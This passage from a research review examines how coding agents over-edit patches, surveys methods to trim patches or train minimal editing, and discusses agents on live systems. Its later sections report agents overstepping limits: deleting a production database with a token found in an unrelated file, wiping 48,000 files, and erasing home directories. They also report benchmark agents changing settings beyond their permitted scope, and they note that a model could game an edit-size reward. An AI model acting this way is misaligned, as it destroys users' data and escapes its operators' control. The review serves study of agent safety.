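2. Revert one block of code and run the agent's tests and the repository's tests.
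3. If they all pass, leave the block out. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat with the next block, but never remove the last remaining block of code.

Only 2,495 of 6,724 patches qualified, mainly because many agents had not left a separate test command that the researchers could rerun. The researchers also tested the simpler idea of stopping as soon as the agent's own tests first passed. The results were:

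| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first passing run | 3,031 | Not measured | Not measured | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Prune with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Prune with the agent's and repository's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Remove only what both the audit and pruning reject | 2,344 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

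Pruning found almost twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. The 89.1 percent figure makes pruning look safer than it was, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the procedure never removes. All the failures must have come from the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which stopped working.

Stopping agents at their first fully passing test run changed little because they had already written most of the unneeded code. Agents kept editing after that point in 62 percent of the attempts that reached it. Undoing those later edits reduced the number of code blocks by only 2 percent and raised the share of needed code from 70 to 71 percent. Most of the later edits affected only tests, documentation and settings or cancelled each other out. However, 83 of the 3,031 patches failed without the later edits.

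### How weak tests remove needed code

Suppose a function should return an empty value when given an empty date. The agent's patch handles empty text in one block and text containing only spaces in another, but its test covers only empty text. Reverting the second block breaks no test, so pruning removes it, even if the developer's fix also handles spaces. In most of the wrong removals in Goel's experiment, neither the agent's tests nor the repository's tests covered the removed behaviour.

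The repository's existing tests are especially weak for this purpose because they do not check the new fix. If pruning relied on them alone, it could remove the fix itself, as long as another block remained. When Goel and colleagues pruned this way, precision fell to 22 percent.

Tests can also protect unneeded code. If an agent adds a feature nobody requested and writes a test for it, removing the feature makes the test fail. In a simulation covering all 6,724 patches, the agents' tests kept 23 percent of the unneeded blocks in place for this reason.

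Pruning with the stricter oracle removed 99.5 percent of the unneeded blocks and no needed ones. This is partly true by definition, because the same oracle graded the result. The oracle also requires the developer's fix, so nobody could use it on a new issue. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle is the quality of the tests rather than the search for blocks to remove.

### TRIM

Pruning can require many test runs, which is a problem when each run is slow. Mathai and colleagues built TRIM to reduce that number by using the agent's trajectory, the record of its edits and test runs. Edits made between two test runs usually belong to the same attempt, so TRIM first tries to remove them together:

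1. Replay the trajectory to find the edits that survived into the final patch, and group them by attempt.
2. Remove one attempt at a time, starting with the latest, and rerun the tests. Keep the removal if the tests pass and the patch is shorter.
3. Regroup the remaining edits by file and repeat.
4. Try to remove each remaining edit individually.

In the Linux memory-leak example, the agent made two edits that each failed the test, then three that passed. TRIM removed both failed attempts and two of the last three edits, leaving the developer's three-line fix.

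The main evaluation used successful repairs of recent Linux kernel crashes by agents in four harnesses. For comparison, the researchers asked another agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, to shrink the same patches. It could run the same tests, and the table shows its best result from three prompts:

| Harness | Lines removed by TRIM | Lines removed by the agent | Bugs with a fix equivalent to the developer's, before and after TRIM |
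|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 32.9% | 10.5% | 22.5% → 23.4% |
| SWE-agent | 17.9% | 11.3% | 23.0% → 22.9% |
| OpenHands | 26.6% | 13.4% | 21.5% → 20.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 26.0% | 12.6% | 20.0% → 19.7% |

Depending on the harness and prompt, 3.8 to 44.9 percent of the agent's attempts were invalid, for example because the crash returned or the patch grew. The researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on CrashFixer's patches, where it removed at most 9.9 percent of the lines. Newer models might do better.

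Ordinary delta debugging, which shrinks a patch without using the trajectory, removed almost as much from CrashFixer's patches as TRIM did, 31.5 percent, but needed about 5,200 test runs instead of 2,600. A kernel test takes about half an hour. Delta debugging needed up to 43 runs for a single bug, which takes more than 21 hours in sequence, while TRIM needed at most 16, or about eight hours.

TRIM also seemed safe on SWE-bench Verified, where 327 of 330 patches still passed after trimming. But it left 237 of the 330 unchanged, so the three failures came from the 93 patches it had shortened. The final check used only the tests for the reported bug, not those for existing behaviour, so it could have missed other damage. Goel's group ran both kinds of test, which may be one reason they found more broken patches.

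Half of the lines TRIM removed there were in scripts for reproducing bugs, and another 36 percent were in build or configuration files. Source code accounted for less than 12 percent. In existing files, patches became 20 percent shorter.

Mathai and colleagues attribute unneeded code to leftovers from the agent's search for a solution, whereas Goel and colleagues found that only 4 percent of it came from debugging steps. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Goel's method would probably classify a failed attempt at the fix as fixing rather than debugging. On the kernel bugs, removing whole attempts made up between a third and two-thirds of TRIM's total reduction. The rest came from trimming attempts that also contained something the final patch needed, which fits Goel's results better.

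### RECAP

Deleting edits cannot shorten a rewritten loop if the program now needs every line of it. Luo and colleagues' tool, RECAP, instead has a small language model rewrite the patch. In one case, an agent had handled four connection settings with four nearly identical blocks, and RECAP replaced the blocks with one equivalent loop.

RECAP gathers the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch, decides whether to refine the patch, and passes it to a model with 27 billion parameters. It can do this in three ways:

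- It can refine every patch.
- It can ask another language model whether a patch is wrong, or is longer than necessary and safe to shorten, and leave the others alone.
- It can refine every patch, run the tests, and return the original if the new version fails.

The researchers assembled 5,540 training examples. For most of them, GPT-5.2 lengthened a developer's concise patch with additions such as needless checks and helper functions. Others paired two correct solutions to a programming exercise, or paired a bug fix with the original commit, which mixed the fix with other kinds of work. A few hundred examples contained an already concise patch, so that the model would also learn to leave such patches alone.

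Supervised fine-tuning on these examples made patches shorter but broke many of them. Across four repair systems, the model solved an average of 276 of 500 tasks after this stage, down from 293 before any training. DPO then raised the average to 332 and made the patches shorter still. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to DPO teaching the model not to cut too much. That explanation is uncertain because the rejected patches in the training pairs were longer than the developer's, not shorter. The pairs may instead have taught the model to prefer correct patches more generally.

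The next table averages the results for the four systems. Atomizer splits a mixed commit into single-purpose changes. AdaPatcher and QiMeng-PRepair, both trained on single functions, write a new repair without seeing the agent's patch.

| Method | Average length compared with the developer's patch | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 242% longer | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked to refine the patch | 18% longer | 57.9% |
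| Atomizer | 294% longer | 26.3% |
| AdaPatcher | 106% longer | 50.8% |
| QiMeng-PRepair | 156% longer | 48.8% |
| RECAP on every patch | 4% longer | 66.4% |
| RECAP with a judge | 10% longer | 66.7% |
| RECAP with tests | 19% longer | 70.8% |

The lengths cover only the tasks each method solved, and SWE-agent strongly affects the average. RECAP cut SWE-agent's patches from 691 percent longer than the developers' to 25 percent longer. It also shortened OpenHands' more typical patches, from 127 percent longer than the developers' to 3 percent shorter, even though only six of the 359 successful ones had contained extra tests or scripts.

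The 70.8 percent is not a fair estimate of how RECAP would perform on new issues, because in that mode RECAP chose between the old and new patches using the same tests that determined the score. Solved tasks therefore stayed solved, and RECAP effectively got a second chance at each unsolved one.

Without tests, refinement solved slightly more tasks on average, but it also broke many patches that had worked. Refining every patch broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches and repaired 121 of the 700 failed ones. With the judge, RECAP broke 74 and repaired 107. A team using either mode without good tests would probably solve slightly more issues overall but would not know which working patches had broken.

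## Training the preference into a model

Developers have to repeat a prompt or a trimming step for every task. Training could instead make small repairs a model's default, without a second model such as RECAP's refiner. The usual pass-or-fail reward does not teach a model to prefer small repairs. *Li²SAO* (2026), a method for training agents that work on whole repositories, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) both use such a reward. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes rewards for software agents as typically tied to whether the task succeeds.

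Training on correctness alone can make edits larger. In an experiment in *QiMeng-PRepair*, the number of lines a model changed eventually exceeded 60 percent of the program's length, even as its repairs became more reliable. A model that makes small edits when told to may still make large ones otherwise. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 40 percentage points when the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits.

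### Four ways to train the same model

Zhu and colleagues compared four training methods on Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They planted one to ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and kept only versions that failed their tests. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on the exact reversals of the planted bugs. For rejection-sampled fine-tuning, the model wrote eight repairs per program and learned from the three smallest that passed. For direct preference optimization (DPO), they paired the smallest and largest passing repairs from those eight attempts. For reinforcement learning, they scored 16 new attempts on correctness and size.

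The researchers then tested each version on 400 programs with familiar types of bug, such as a shifted loop boundary. They also tested it on 20 unfamiliar types, such as ending a loop where the code should only skip one step. They used LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, to check whether the training had damaged other abilities. The untrained model scored 32.6 percent on LiveCodeBench.

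| Method | Passed, familiar bugs | Excess edit distance | Passed, unfamiliar bugs | Excess edit distance | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93% | 0.002 | 46% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78% | 0.100 | 78% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75% | 0.021 | 79% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 0.046 | 78% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model fixed familiar kinds of bugs almost perfectly, but it had mostly learned to undo particular kinds of damage. It failed on more than half of unfamiliar bugs, and its score on general problems fell by almost half. Its edits on unfamiliar bugs were tiny, but this means little because only the successful repairs were measured.

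DPO kept its pass rate on unfamiliar bugs, but it made more than four times as much excess change, meaning edits beyond the minimum needed, as it did on familiar ones. Reinforcement learning and rejection-sampled fine-tuning each made about the same amount of excess change in both tests, but reinforcement learning made only about half as much as rejection-sampled fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that did not reduce general coding ability. Zhu and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that supervised training can overfit to narrow artificial data, while reinforcement learning better preserves a model's existing abilities.

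A repeat of the comparison used exactly one bug per program and included the untrained model as a baseline. The untrained model passed 74.5 percent of the tests with an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning cut the excess to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged at 75.3 percent. DPO cut the excess further, to 0.013, but lowered the pass rate to 64 percent. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate to 39 percent.

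Reinforcement learning also had twice as many attempts per program to learn from as DPO, 16 instead of eight. When it was limited to eight, the model still passed 76 percent of the unfamiliar tasks with an excess of 0.030, so the extra attempts do not explain its advantage.

### When a correct repair scores below a failure

The reward in this experiment was −0.2 for a repair that failed the tests or could not run. A repair that passed earned:

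reward = 0.1 − e

Here e is the excess edit distance. This gives:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes, excess of 0 | 0.10 |
| Passes, excess of 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fails | −0.20 |
| Passes, excess of 0.3 | −0.20 |
| Passes, excess of 0.4 | −0.30 |

A correct repair with an excess of 0.3 scores the same as a failed one, and with any more excess it scores lower. In a 100-token function with a one-token bug, adding about 44 tokens of input checks, or roughly four lines in a ten-line function, is enough to pass that threshold. GPT-5.4 with reasoning had an average excess of 0.39 in the main benchmark, so a typical correct repair by that model would score −0.29.

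Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same program. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts fail and the other eight pass with an excess of 0.4. The average reward is −0.25, with the failures above it and the working repairs below it, so training makes failure more likely. If a few attempts pass with small edits, they raise the average and receive most of the reinforcement. This is presumably what usually happened, since the pass rate did not fall.

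This ranking makes sense for the programs in the experiment. Each has a known repair that only undoes planted bugs, so a very large edit usually means the model replaced the code instead of finding the fault. The ranking is harder to justify elsewhere, because a valid alternative repair can also have a high excess, and this reward could score it below a failure. For a fault in a real repository, the developer's patch would have to stand in for the known repair, and a useful check that the developer had not thought of would then count as excess.

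Whether a large correct patch is worse than a failed one also depends on what happens next. If a colleague reviews every patch, a failure does little harm because the tests expose it, while a rewrite takes time to read and may hide new faults. If customers cannot pay until somebody fixes the checkout page, almost any working repair is better than none. Designers who want every correct repair to outscore every failure could raise the 0.1 to 0.8, since the excess is always below 1. Smaller correct repairs would still score higher than larger ones.

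Zhu and colleagues also tried other rewards:

| Reward | Passed, unfamiliar bugs | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit size and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

Rewarding correctness alone led to the fewest correct repairs and the largest edits. The difference in pass rate is about 19 tasks out of 400. Penalizing complexity made the code more complex, perhaps because the measure is too coarse for one-token bugs.

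Rewarding only small edits worked surprisingly well, but the researchers attribute this largely to their data, which was designed so that correct solutions are small edits. On ordinary tasks, an empty patch would get the highest reward unless failure was also penalised.

### A preference or a new skill

Training usually adjusts all of a model's parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves them alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Apart from a scaling factor, it replaces each large matrix of parameters W with:

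W + B × A

B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the adapter's rank. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. A rank-1 adapter adds 2,000 numbers and a rank-64 adapter adds 128,000.

At rank 1, the model passed 73.8 percent of the unfamiliar tasks with an excess of 0.166. At rank 16, it passed 80.5 percent with an excess of 0.087. Higher ranks did not improve the pass rate, but the excess kept falling, to 0.051 at rank 64, which is nearly the same as when Zhu and colleagues trained every parameter. They conclude that minimal editing is more a stylistic preference than a new coding skill.

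The effect of prompts supports this reading, because a model that edits less when asked must already be able to. The adapter result is weaker evidence on its own, because small adapters can also teach skills and the pass rate at first rose with the rank.

The training also takes little compute. A run of 100 steps on the four-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight GPUs. The excess fell steadily in models with up to 14 billion parameters trained the same way, while the pass rate held or improved.

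The models, which had trained on artificial bugs in Python, were then tested on real bugs in Java programs from the Defects4J collection. The test used only bugs confined to a single method (Java's term for a function).

| Model | Bugs repaired | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
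| 14 billion parameters, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14 billion parameters, trained | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The models still preferred small edits when working in another language and when fixing people's mistakes. But the smaller model repaired only about one bug in 14, and the larger one about one in seven. The bugs they repaired were probably the easiest, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would edit code when a fault is hard to find.

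### Rewarding small edits without a known repair

*QiMeng-PRepair* uses a reward that needs no reference solution. It measures a repair's edit cost c, the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the faulty program, and compares it with the model's other attempts at the same bug. A failed repair earns 0. A correct one earns:

reward = 1 − β × σ((c − m) / s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the edit costs among the correct attempts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the weight of the deduction. The deduction applies only if enough of the attempts are correct, with α setting the required share. Otherwise, every correct repair earns the full 1 point.

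With β at 0.05, a correct repair gets a reward of 0.987 if its edit size is one standard deviation below the mean, and 0.963 if it is one standard deviation above. No correct repair can score below 0.95, so a working rewrite always scores higher than a failed attempt. These small differences can still matter because this type of training normally rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. When every attempt in a group passes, their rewards differ only because of edit size.

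The researchers had a model plant bugs in working programs and then trained it to repair them. Their strictest measure counts repairs that pass the tests and cost no more than the known repair. These results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with one language for ordinary programs and one for designing computer chips:

| Training | Python, passed | Python, passed with a minimal edit | Verilog, passed | Verilog, passed with a minimal edit |
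|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but the prompt asks for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In Verilog, a chip-design language, rewarding correctness alone improved the pass rate by 11 points but nearly eliminated minimal repairs. Adding the deduction for size brought minimal repairs back without losing any correct ones. A KL penalty alone would only have preserved the original model's odds of choosing a short repair over an equally rewarded rewrite.

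Nearly every correct Verilog repair was also minimal, but this result may look better than it should because the test may have been close to the training data. Models planted the bugs in both sets, using programs from the same collection. A harder test, in which the researchers trained on Python and tested on Verilog, still supports the method. The reward for correctness lowered the pass rate from 57 to 49 percent, while the edit-aware reward kept it stable and made more of the repairs minimal.

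The gains were less clear for a model with three billion parameters. Training raised its pass rate from 54 to 79 percent when it had one attempt at each Python bug. With ten attempts, the untrained model solved 86 percent of the bugs and the trained model solved 81 percent, so training had apparently made its attempts more alike.

The threshold α mattered little. Applying the deduction to all correct repairs, whatever the group's success rate, lowered the Python pass rate by half a point. Raising the deduction's weight β from 0.05 to 0.25 did more harm, cutting the pass rate from 91.2 to 88.8 percent and reducing the share of minimal repairs. The best settings depend on how difficult the training tasks are, and developers still have to find them by trial and error.

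Models can also produce small edits faster with software that uses the original code as a draft and generates only the parts that differ. With this technique, the edit-aware training made repairs up to 15 percent faster to produce, while training for correctness alone made them up to 35 percent slower.

### Teaching a model to copy what already works

The failure of supervised fine-tuning in the Qwen3-4B experiment does not rule out every supervised method. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, changed which parts of an example the model learns most from. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the corrected program the same weight, whether the token is new or was already in the faulty version. PAFT minimises a weighted average instead:

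loss = Σ wₜ × ℓₜ / Σ wₜ

The term ℓₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position t. The weight wₜ is 2 if the token can be copied from the faulty program and 1 otherwise. In a 100-token function with one wrong token, the 99 copied tokens have a combined weight of 198, and the correction has a weight of 1. The method therefore puts less emphasis on the correction than ordinary training does. It works by penalizing the model more heavily for changing code that should stay.

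Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs, mostly solutions to easier programming problems, and presented the pairs with the smallest edits first. They also had the model learn to predict the prompt, which included the faulty code. The next table shows results on Defects4J for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B:

| Method | Bugs repaired on the first attempt | Average edit, in characters |
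|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.8% | 143 |
| No training, but the prompt asks for a minimal change | 8.3% | 149 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 94 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112 |
| PAFT with equal weights | 8.3% | 111 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 81 |

About half of the improvement in repairs over ordinary fine-tuning came before the researchers added the weights. Adding them produced the rest and shortened the average edit from 111 to 81 characters. Setting the weight for copied tokens too high, at 4, brought the share of bugs repaired back down to 8.2 percent and lengthened the average edit to 107 characters, probably because the model no longer learned enough about the corrections.

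Each average covers only the bugs that method could repair, so part of the difference may come from which bugs those were. PAFT also helped another model, OpenCoder-8B, on simpler, single-function bugs. Its success rate was 50 percent with PAFT, compared with 33 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and its edits were shorter.

In this study, even ordinary fine-tuning did not cause the collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the corrected programs contained many kinds of mistake, whereas the planted bugs came from a short list. Yang and colleagues also trained only adapters, which limits how far a model can drift. They did not measure general coding ability, so it is unclear whether PAFT would avoid the losses in the right-hand column of the first table.

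### AdaPatcher

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, split the task between two models. A locator marks the lines that seem faulty, using a record of how the program's variables changed during a failed test. A modifier then rewrites the program with those lines marked. The last stage trains the modifier on pairs of repairs with a variant of DPO, whose loss is:

loss = −ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − g)

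r(y) = β × ln(P(y) / P₀(y))

g = λ × max(0, ln(P₀(y⁺) / P(y⁺)))

Here, y⁺ is the preferred repair and y⁻ is the other one. P₀ denotes the probabilities before this stage, P denotes the current probabilities, and β and λ are fixed weights.

The term g corrects a weakness of ordinary DPO, which depends only on the gap between the two repairs. If training lowers the probability of the good repair from 10 to 5 percent and that of the bad one from 10 to 1 percent, the gap widens in the right direction, but the model writes the good repair half as often as before. Here g equals 0.69λ, which counteracts the decline.

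This stage made very little difference. It raised the share of lines that matched the original program from 56.8 to 57.2 percent and lowered the share of programs repaired from 32.1 to 32.0 percent. This may be partly because the preferred repair in each pair was correct and small while the rejected one was wrong and large, so the model could learn to tell them apart without learning to prefer small repairs.

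Telling the modifier where to look helped more. Without training to use the marked lines, it repaired 28.1 percent of the programs and kept 54.4 percent of the lines. Marking the lines also helped GPT-4o, which the researchers did not train. The share of programs it repaired rose from 62.8 to 67.6 percent, and the share of original lines in its repairs rose from 27 to 49 percent. Some over-editing may therefore come from not knowing where the fault is, which a preference for small edits would not fix.

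Zhu and colleagues tested the same loss on Qwen3-4B with their own pairs, in which both repairs were correct. The model passed 71.8 percent of the unfamiliar tasks with an excess of 0.064. Reinforcement learning did better on both measures, with a pass rate of 78.2 percent and an excess of 0.050. Zhu and colleagues did not test the locator.

### Removing unneeded code from training examples

Agents also learn from records of successful work on whole repositories, and those records contain over-editing. Goel and colleagues recommend removing code that isn't needed to pass the tests before using the records for supervised fine-tuning. Deleting only leftover debugging steps would not be enough, because agents write most of the unneeded code while making the fix.

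This carries the same risk as trimming finished patches. If a cleaning program deleted every block that the tests did not require, more than a third of its deletions would remove behaviour that the developer's fix also included.

Training data, unlike new issues, usually come with the developer's fix, so the stricter oracle, which relies on that fix, could guide the cleaning. A cleaned example also has to stay consistent. If an agent wrote an unneeded check in its tenth step, later steps may show that check in the file or in the test output, so somebody would have to replay the run without it.

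Goel and colleagues did not train a model on cleaned examples. The closest evidence comes from rejection-sampled fine-tuning, which also selects concise successes. In the test with one bug per program, it reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.061 without lowering the pass rate, but reinforcement learning reduced the excess much more. In the main experiment, rejection-sampled fine-tuning also lowered general coding performance by seven points.

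In *Free Idea*, the programmer Kent Beck makes the broader proposal of training models on changes instead of finished code. Experienced programmers work in small, safe steps, such as restructuring code separately from changing its behaviour. Finished code does not show the order of the changes that produced it, so a model trained only on finished code has few examples of such steps to learn from. In Beck's experience, a prompt can get a model to work this way a little, but the model stops "at the first signs of resistance".

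### What OpenAI has said about its training

AI companies publish little about how they reward edits. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". A PR, or pull request, is a patch that a developer submits for review. Reviewers often prefer short patches, but "PR preferences" could equally refer to naming or layout.

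*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that most of the lines edited by GPT-5.1-Codex, a later model in the series, were unnecessary, even though the model was told to edit minimally. If OpenAI trained that model with the same aim, the training did not produce small repairs on this kind of task.

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, OpenAI reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model was working, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. This reward depends more on which code the model changes than on how much it changes. The model would lose the reward for reverting one line of the user's work, but not for making a 60-line repair elsewhere.

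### Larger models, longer tasks and live systems

The models trained in these experiments had three to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. Larger models may have less to gain from training, because they respond better to instructions. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, asking for minimal changes raised the share of minimal Python repairs from 52 to 63 percent for GPT-4 and from 45 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not help the three-billion-parameter model. But the trained seven-billion-parameter model reached 82 percent, so training may still add something that a prompt does not.

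The training tasks were also short, mostly single functions or files. *QiMeng-PRepair* suggests that its method should also suit whole projects, where models usually write patches and have less chance to regenerate everything. But the agents that Goel and colleagues studied also wrote patches in whole projects, and they still added unneeded blocks. In a long task, an agent also makes many edits and runs many commands before it receives a single reward, so it is harder to tell during training which step went too far.

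One could instead deduct reward for each block of a patch's code that the tests don't require. Agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified average about two blocks, so checking every block in 16 attempts at a task would take roughly 35 additional test runs. A model might learn to exploit this reward by writing unneeded code directly next to the fix, so that both count as one necessary block. It might also stop handling cases that the tests don't cover.

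Every program in Zhu and colleagues' experiment contained a bug, so the model never had to recognise that no change was needed, and training may not have reduced its action bias.

It is also uncertain whether a preference learned from source code would carry over to how an agent treats a running service. These rewards count changed tokens or lines, not the components and users a change can affect. An agent trained on them might become more careful in general, or it might only learn to make short edits. In the second case, it could choose to delete an environment rather than repair it, because the command to delete is often shorter.

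## Agents that act on live systems

The number of changed lines is a poor measure of an agent's effect on a live system, because the effect of a command depends on the state of the system when it runs. Deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a service's data, takes one line whether the volume holds spare test data or the only copy of customers' orders. Before it acts, the agent therefore has to check what the command will affect and whether it can be undone. For a volume, this means checking which services and users depend on it and whether a usable copy exists elsewhere.

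### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request to its host, Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It authorised the request with a token (a kind of digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

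In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the request and says it took effect immediately and could not be undone. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, although the setup process made it easy to create a broad one, and that Railway also kept off-site backups. Railway recovered the data, two days later according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Crane's post predates the recovery, so it overstates the permanent loss, but the rental companies had already spent a Saturday without their recent bookings.

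The smaller action was to correct the staging credential, or to report the mismatch and ask. Neither account suggests that the agent was unable to do this. The agent could not tell from the request how far the deletion would reach, because the volume's identifier was a string of characters that didn't mention production. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of an action even when that explanation is false.

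The only account of the second incident is second-hand. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, published in September, summarises a TechRadar report about an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. One of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment. The agent treated junctions, which are Windows links to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the files' history.

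Here the agent could have built the new test environment in an empty folder and left the old one alone, or removed the links without following them. The links were junctions, which a program treats as ordinary folders unless it checks for them.

OpenAI has acknowledged a third kind of deletion. The Decoder reports that in "a handful" of cases, GPT-5.6 erased a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by reusing HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, and then deleted the real home directory. In these cases, users had given the model full access to the computer without a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can touch. OpenAI describes the cases as honest mistakes and extremely rare. A new variable name would have been enough, but the model reused one that still referred to the user's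 files.

A preference for short edits would not have prevented these deletions, but a habit of checking what a deletion will reach might have.

### Whether benchmarks count the damage

Benchmarks for operations agents put an agent in charge of a running test system, introduce a fault and check the repair. The best-known ones score recovery and ignore damage elsewhere, according to a comparison by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*. They list AIOpsLab, ITBench and *SREGym* (2026) among these. Their own benchmark does check for damage, and Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, measure it separately:

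| Benchmark | When a repair counts | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | Not scored |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | Not scored |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Not scored |
| Incident-Arena | The service stays healthy under traffic, and the repair survives a restart | Any change outside the permitted scope fails the task |
| SRE-Marathon | The symptom disappears and stays away | Reported beside the score; only attempts at forbidden actions lower it |

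An agent that deleted an environment and recreated it could pass the first three, as long as the new environment worked. The best repair rate that Tian and colleagues cite for SREGym, 78.5 percent, may therefore include repairs with serious side effects. Results can be very different when a benchmark checks for safety. On a database benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9 percent.

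Incident-Arena has 20 tasks on three realistic applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat system. Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total, and the best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64 percent of the time. In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. The setting is known in 439 of these cases, and in 261 of those 439 it belonged to a different part of the system from the fault.

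Agents also kept making changes after they had done everything in the reference solution. Those that made no further changes passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that did. The extra changes may not have caused the gap, because an agent is more likely to keep working when its repair has not yet taken effect. But in 38 failures, the agent clearly undid its own fix by correcting a database's connection limit and then raising it above the allowed maximum.

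Checking an agent's changes against a list of permitted ones is a coarse way to measure their reach. The agent fails the task for any change to the wrong setting, whether harmless or disastrous, and it might also fail for a safe repair that the designers did not foresee.

SRE-Marathon comes closer to measuring the effect on users. It introduces about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and calls the agent every two minutes. Its risk measure is the share of an agent's actions that reach beyond the services affected by the incident or break an explicit ban. For one agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, the share was 34.9 percent. The main score halves if an agent attempts something forbidden, such as deleting the entire test environment, but no agent did. Ordinary out-of-scope actions do not lower the score.

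Tian and colleagues also compare the errors and delays users experience to those in a run with the same faults but no agent, an inaction baseline like those in research on impact penalties. With one method based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, only 1.5 percent of the actions were out of scope, yet users had about 50 percent more trouble than with no agent. The same method with GPT-5.6 Luna left users slightly better off. Each figure averages runs on just three applications, so chance may explain part of the difference, but an agent can evidently do harm while staying within its scope.

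A low risk score can also mean that an agent achieved little. Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions with either model, but it repaired no faults in time. Neither benchmark measures how quickly or completely someone could undo the agent's actions.

### When the instruction leaves the target open

The PocketOS agent deleted a volume without establishing which one it was. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents act under that kind of uncertainty. The researchers wrote 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether the work was on a contained system or a shared production one. The agents worked without asking for confirmation.

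Mentioning production made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent of runs on production systems. In the runs where they acted, agents touched the wrong object or went further than necessary 56 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the agent and model.

How precisely the instruction named the target mattered much more. When it named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing else in 68 percent of the runs where they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", they did so in only 9 percent. Agents exceeded the proper scope most often on shared infrastructure, where they did so in 77 percent of all runs. A change to traffic routing or storage limits there affects more than the object the user had in mind.

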